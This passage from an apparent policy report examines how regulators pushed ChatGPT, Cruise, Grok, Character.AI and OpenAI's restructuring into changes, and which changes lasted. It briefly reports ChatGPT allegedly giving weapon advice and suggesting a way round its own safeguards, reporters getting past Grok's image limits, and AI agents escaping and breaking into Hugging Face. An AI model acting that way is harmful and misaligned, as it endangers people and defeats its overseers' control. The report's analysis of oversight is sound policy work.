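The chatbot's own answers need testing too. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises reporting by the magazine *Mother Jones*, which alleges that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar practical advice about weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies. An earlier article in the magazine alleged that ChatGPT suggested a way round its own safeguards. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her requests and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both accounts could be true, since a model that refuses 1,800 requests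 can still give dangerous help on the next. A test that the model fails if it gives unsafe help in any attempt, the standard OpenAI later used for jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, could catch this.

The refusals themselves are also a warning sign. Few users receive hundreds of them, and a company can count them without anyone reading the conversations. At least some came after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025, so they came after it had banned her first account. If OpenAI had sent accounts with very high numbers of refusals to its reviewers, they might have found her second account months before the attack.

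Today's incident-reporting laws would not have required a report in June 2025, since they don't normally cover users' threats. A duty to report every violent conversation would have been too broad and would have overwhelmed the authority with harmless cases. Reporting yearly totals of bans and referrals would have taken much less work. The totals would not have identified Van Rootselaar, but a very low referral rate could have led officials to ask about the criteria for referrals.

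A narrower duty could require companies to tell an independent body whenever trained reviewers recommend calling the police and a manager decides against it. There should be few such cases, and a trained reviewer would already have judged each one serious enough to report. If the lawsuits describe June 2025 accurately, this rule would have brought Van Rootselaar's conversations to that body's attention about eight months before the shooting. The body might still have agreed with OpenAI's decision not to call the police, or the police might have found no grounds to act.

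## Which other legal tools have changed company practice, and did the changes last?

Canada's ministers threatened OpenAI with a law they had not yet written. Authorities that could stop a product or a corporate deal have won more specific changes, sometimes faster. Those changes lasted best where the authority could still withhold something afterwards. Only one of the five interventions below came before anyone was harmed.

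| Case | Trigger | Legal power | Demand | Change in practice | Time | Who checked | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order: Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Leak of users' data | Order to stop processing personal data | Nine measures, seven of them before the ban could end | Privacy notice, ways to object to training, an age question | 29 days | Italy's data-protection authority | A court annulled the later fine, but not the 2023 order |
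| Permit suspension: California and Cruise, 2023 | A driverless car dragged a pedestrian, and the state said Cruise hid it | Suspension of permits | Correct the faults, with no deadline | Whole fleet grounded, 950 cars recalled | 22 days from crash to suspension | State and federal road agencies, then prosecutors | The owner left the business in 2024 |
| Parallel investigations: Grok, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Online-safety and consumer law, national blocks | Stop producing the images | Limits on editing pictures of real people | About two weeks | Regulators, and reporters who tested it | Reporters got past the limits within weeks |
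| Lawsuits and attorneys general: Character.AI, 2024–25 | A teenager's suicide | Damages claims and investigations | Compensation and a safer design | No open-ended chat for under-18s | 13 months from the first suit over a death | Mainly the company | No order required the change, so the company could reverse it |
| Conditions on a deal: OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Plan to end a charity's control | Supervision of charities | Keep the charity in control and put its mission first on safety | Binding governance terms | Just over a year | Two state attorneys general | Yes on paper, but outsiders can see little of the practice |

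### Italy got what it tied to the ban

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and some subscribers' payment information. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italians' personal data, as the Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI switched it off in Italy.

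Within four days, OpenAI asked for a meeting. On 11 April the authority set its terms, nine measures listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). Seven were due by 30 April, and the ban would end once OpenAI had taken them. The company had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object, and correct or erase false statements about them. It also had to ask users their age and stop relying on its contract with them as the legal basis for training on their data. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

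The other two measures had later deadlines and did not delay ChatGPT's return. One was a plan for real age verification, due by 31 May. The other was an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, due by 15 May.

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the charges included never launching the campaign and having no age verification system, though the second charge may partly concern the months before the ban.

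The regulator made all nine demands of OpenAI in one document. OpenAI says it met the seven required to get ChatGPT back, and it neglected at least one of the other two. The ban may not explain the whole difference, because the campaign also required the two sides to agree on its content, which made it harder to carry out. But the incentives were very unequal. The actual fine was €15 million. Suppose that the campaign would have cost €5 million, and that OpenAI saw a 50% chance of being fined and a 50% chance of then overturning the fine. The expected cost of refusing would have been 0.5 × 0.5 × €15 million, or €3.75 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign. Under a ban, the company's losses grow every day until it complies.

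A Rome court suspended OpenAI's fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Under EU privacy rules, a company based in one member country answers mainly to that country's regulator. The court held that Italy should have handed over the case once Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The allegations will presumably go to Ireland, more than three years after the leak.

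PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* rightly calls this a structural weakness in European enforcement, since a company can change its main regulator halfway through an investigation. But the dates don't show that OpenAI was dodging the ban, because it had set up the Irish subsidiary six days before the Garante issued the order. National regulators can also still take urgent, provisional measures, so the ruling weakens long investigations much more than emergency bans.

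### Cruise and the missing footage

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi ran her over and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and the company didn't mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run a driverless service and to test without a driver. Its two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

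Cruise had also misinformed the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA. Staff tried to show it a video that included the dragging, but that part failed to play. They supplied a copy the same day. However, Cruise's written crash report left out the dragging, and a second report ten days after the crash didn't correct the omission. The company later admitted filing a false report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The reporting duty alone would have left both agencies with a misleading account. They found the truth because they could demand the recording and because government agencies shared information.

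California's order applied only in that state and still let Cruise test there with a safety driver. Hull and Welch reported that the company stopped its driverless cars everywhere within days, to "earn public trust" (*GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023). The regulator caused the stop in California, but publicity contributed at least as much as the order to the wider one. About a month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Fortune, 2024).

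The changes to Cruise's reporting came much later. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and submit a plan for complete crash reports. It also agreed to meet the agency every quarter and disclose how far its cars had driven, which raw crash counts don't show. That November, it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on the programme every year for three years.

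These terms were well designed but had almost no time to work. ABC7's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) reported on 10 December that GM would stop funding the service, citing the time and cost involved and growing competition. More than a year of disruption probably made that cost harder to justify, but it is impossible to know by how much, or whether Cruise would have kept filing honest reports once the supervision ended.

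### OpenAI needed permission to restructure

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2024 it planned to remove its business from the charity's control. This gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware unusual power over the company. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of charities registered there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

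Delaware opened its review in October 2024. The following year, after "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general, OpenAI proposed instead to leave the charity in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a social purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general accepted the revised plan in October 2025, subject to conditions. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* also credits the talks with several changes, though the company had just won approval and had reason to give the attorneys general credit.

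Before the agreement, the charity's Safety and Security Committee could already halt the release of a model, even one that met OpenAI's own risk limits. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) specifies that the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, and traces the committee's role to a board decision of September 2024. The agreement gave California a new right to advance notice of any material change to that authority.

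Other terms of the agreement did more. On safety and security, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The main difference from the promises OpenAI later made to Canada is that it could abandon those without breaking an agreement.

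OpenAI has met the terms that are easiest to check. It had a year to add a second director who serves only on the charity's board, and on 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The OpenAI Foundation, as the charity is now called, also put him on the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, notes that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and that nine of the 11 directors still served on both boards afterward.

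It is much harder to tell whether the committee is doing its job. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 trial that it had twice formally asked to delay a model and met no resistance. That is good evidence that the committee can delay models. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the agreement, notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used this power, so the delays may have had nothing to do with the agreement.

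The coalition also found no public evidence that the charity had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before they broke into Hugging Face in July. A part-time committee can stop a dangerous test only if someone tells it about the danger. The attorneys general could ask for those briefings at their quarterly meetings, and California is already investigating the break-in.

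### What publicity did to Grok and Character.AI

The other two companies were under pressure from so many directions that no single authority can take the credit.

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that people used it to generate millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent. On 9 January 2026, amid an international outcry, the social network X restricted Grok's image tool there to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for paying users.

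The first restriction came before those blocks and investigations, so they can't have caused it, although the company could see similar action coming. The second was stricter and followed within five days, after two countries had cut off access, so legal pressure probably sped it up. But the second restriction didn't fix the problem. When Reuters reporters tried the chatbot itself in early February, it still made sexualised pictures in most of their attempts, even when they said the person had not consented.

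Character.AI let people hold long conversations with invented characters. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of them. That December, the company introduced a more restricted model for teenagers, and Texas opened an investigation. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the mother's case go ahead. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies in September, and on 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

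The next day, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. Since the company had already tried a milder fix, it probably wouldn't have gone this far without the pressure. But the lawsuits, the investigations, the bill and the bad press all pushed it in the same direction, and its own account doesn't show how much each contributed.

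### When does pressure work?

In the clearest cases, pressure seems to have worked because an authority could block something the company valued and specify what the company had to do to proceed. Italy could keep ChatGPT offline, and it gave OpenAI a list of requirements. The attorneys general could oppose a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted, and they negotiated specific terms.

The Cruise case shows why the remedy matters. The DMV took away what the company valued most, but told it only to correct "the deficiencies that caused the suspension" and set no date. The order made the streets safer immediately because the cars stopped running, but it gave Cruise much less guidance on how to return. Some vagueness was reasonable, because the DMV couldn't redesign the car's software and Cruise had just misled it about the facts. But once the accident had shown the need for a stress test, the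 DMV could still have required one with a pass mark, such as a set of simulated collisions in which the car must detect a person underneath it and stay still.

The Italian fine is the best example of pressure that failed. By 2024, the authority had a specific remedy, a second order to run the campaign, this time for six months. But ChatGPT had been back for a year and a half, so the authority could no longer use its return as leverage, and the court then removed the fine. An authority should therefore keep some leverage until the company has carried out the last measure. Italy could have let existing users return in April and barred new sign-ups until the campaign had begun.

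Character.AI fits this explanation less well. It withdrew its main product from teenagers, a more drastic step than OpenAI took in Italy, though no authority had shut it down or was about to. The most likely reason is that lawsuits and investigations could cost the company more than its teenage users were worth to it. Lawsuits can therefore make a practice too expensive to continue, as a power to stop a product can. But the lawsuits took 13 months to bring about this change, and they depend on someone having been harmed.

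### Objections to governing by pressure

One objection is that officials strike these bargains in private. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked California's attorney general to reopen the OpenAI deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported soon after the signing that OpenAI did not answer questions about how the charity would stay independent. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) came from campaigners who disliked the outcome but called it "a substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal.

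Even if the bargaining has to be private, the results can be published. California published its agreement with OpenAI, which is how outsiders know that the committee already had its main power before the agreement. But the state did not require OpenAI to publish the contract that gives the committee a right of approval over safety decisions, so the public can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". Publishing that contract, with any trade secrets removed, would answer much of the objection.

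People may also be protected only where the regulator is strong. Italy required some privacy tools only for people connecting from Italy. Owen and Hayes wrote that Canada was the only G7 country with neither a digital safety regulator nor a law on online harms. But a change made for one authority can spread when running two versions would be awkward or embarrassing. Cruise grounded its cars even in states that hadn't ordered it to, and OpenAI can't have a separate board for California. Regulators in small countries will get more from demanding changes like these than from demanding features that a company can switch on for one country alone.

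Fixes made quickly can be weak. OpenAI had 19 days to meet Italy's first seven demands, and the age check among them relied on whatever age a user typed in, so a ten-year-old could get past it by lying. The authority knew this and separately asked for a plan to verify ages properly by September. Starting with a crude fix and improving it later is sensible when children are already using the product, but giving up the ban after the crude fix was a mistake. X's first restriction on Grok was worse, because it mostly limited the image tool to paying users.

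The most troubling objection is that officials can use the same powers for political ends. Even the OpenAI deal has a trace of this. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won, alongside safety. Keeping jobs in the state doesn't make a model safer, and an official who wants both could accept weaker safety terms to get the jobs. There is no evidence that Bonta did this, but the public can't rule it out.

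Procedural safeguards are the best protection when regulators act urgently. The president of the Italian authority issued the first order on his own, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) recounts, but his colleagues had to ratify it and OpenAI could go to court. In California, Cruise had the right to a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, although its cars stayed off the road in the meantime. Both regulators also published the legal grounds for their actions. The Commerce Department offered no comparable public standard when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The safeguards took the Italian and Californian regulators very little time, so urgency is a poor reason to omit them.

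### Only one came before the harm

Four of the five interventions followed an injury, a death, a data leak or the spread of large numbers of abusive images. In the fifth, the attorneys general acted on OpenAI's restructuring before the plan had hurt anyone. They could act early because OpenAI needed them to agree, or at least not object, before it could go ahead.

Few other AI companies will need the same favour. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the structures of the leading developers and notes that Google is a traditional for-profit company, so it has no charitable mission for an attorney general to protect. Lévesque argues that all of them put financial interests first, whatever their structure. That may be too strong for OpenAI, whose committee has delayed models at least twice, but nobody outside the company knows what those delays cost it.

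Italy's ban was also partly preventive. The nine measures dealt with training data, false statements about people and children's access, all of which the authority could have raised on the day ChatGPT launched. None of them would have stopped the leak that prompted the ban.

Permits are the tool an authority could most easily use earlier. California had licensed Cruise before the crash, so the DMV could have set conditions from the start, such as requiring the company to hand over the complete recording of any collision within a day. The DMV also didn't need a new law or a judge's permission to suspend the service. No American state requires such a permit for developers of general-purpose models, though New York will soon require large developers to register.
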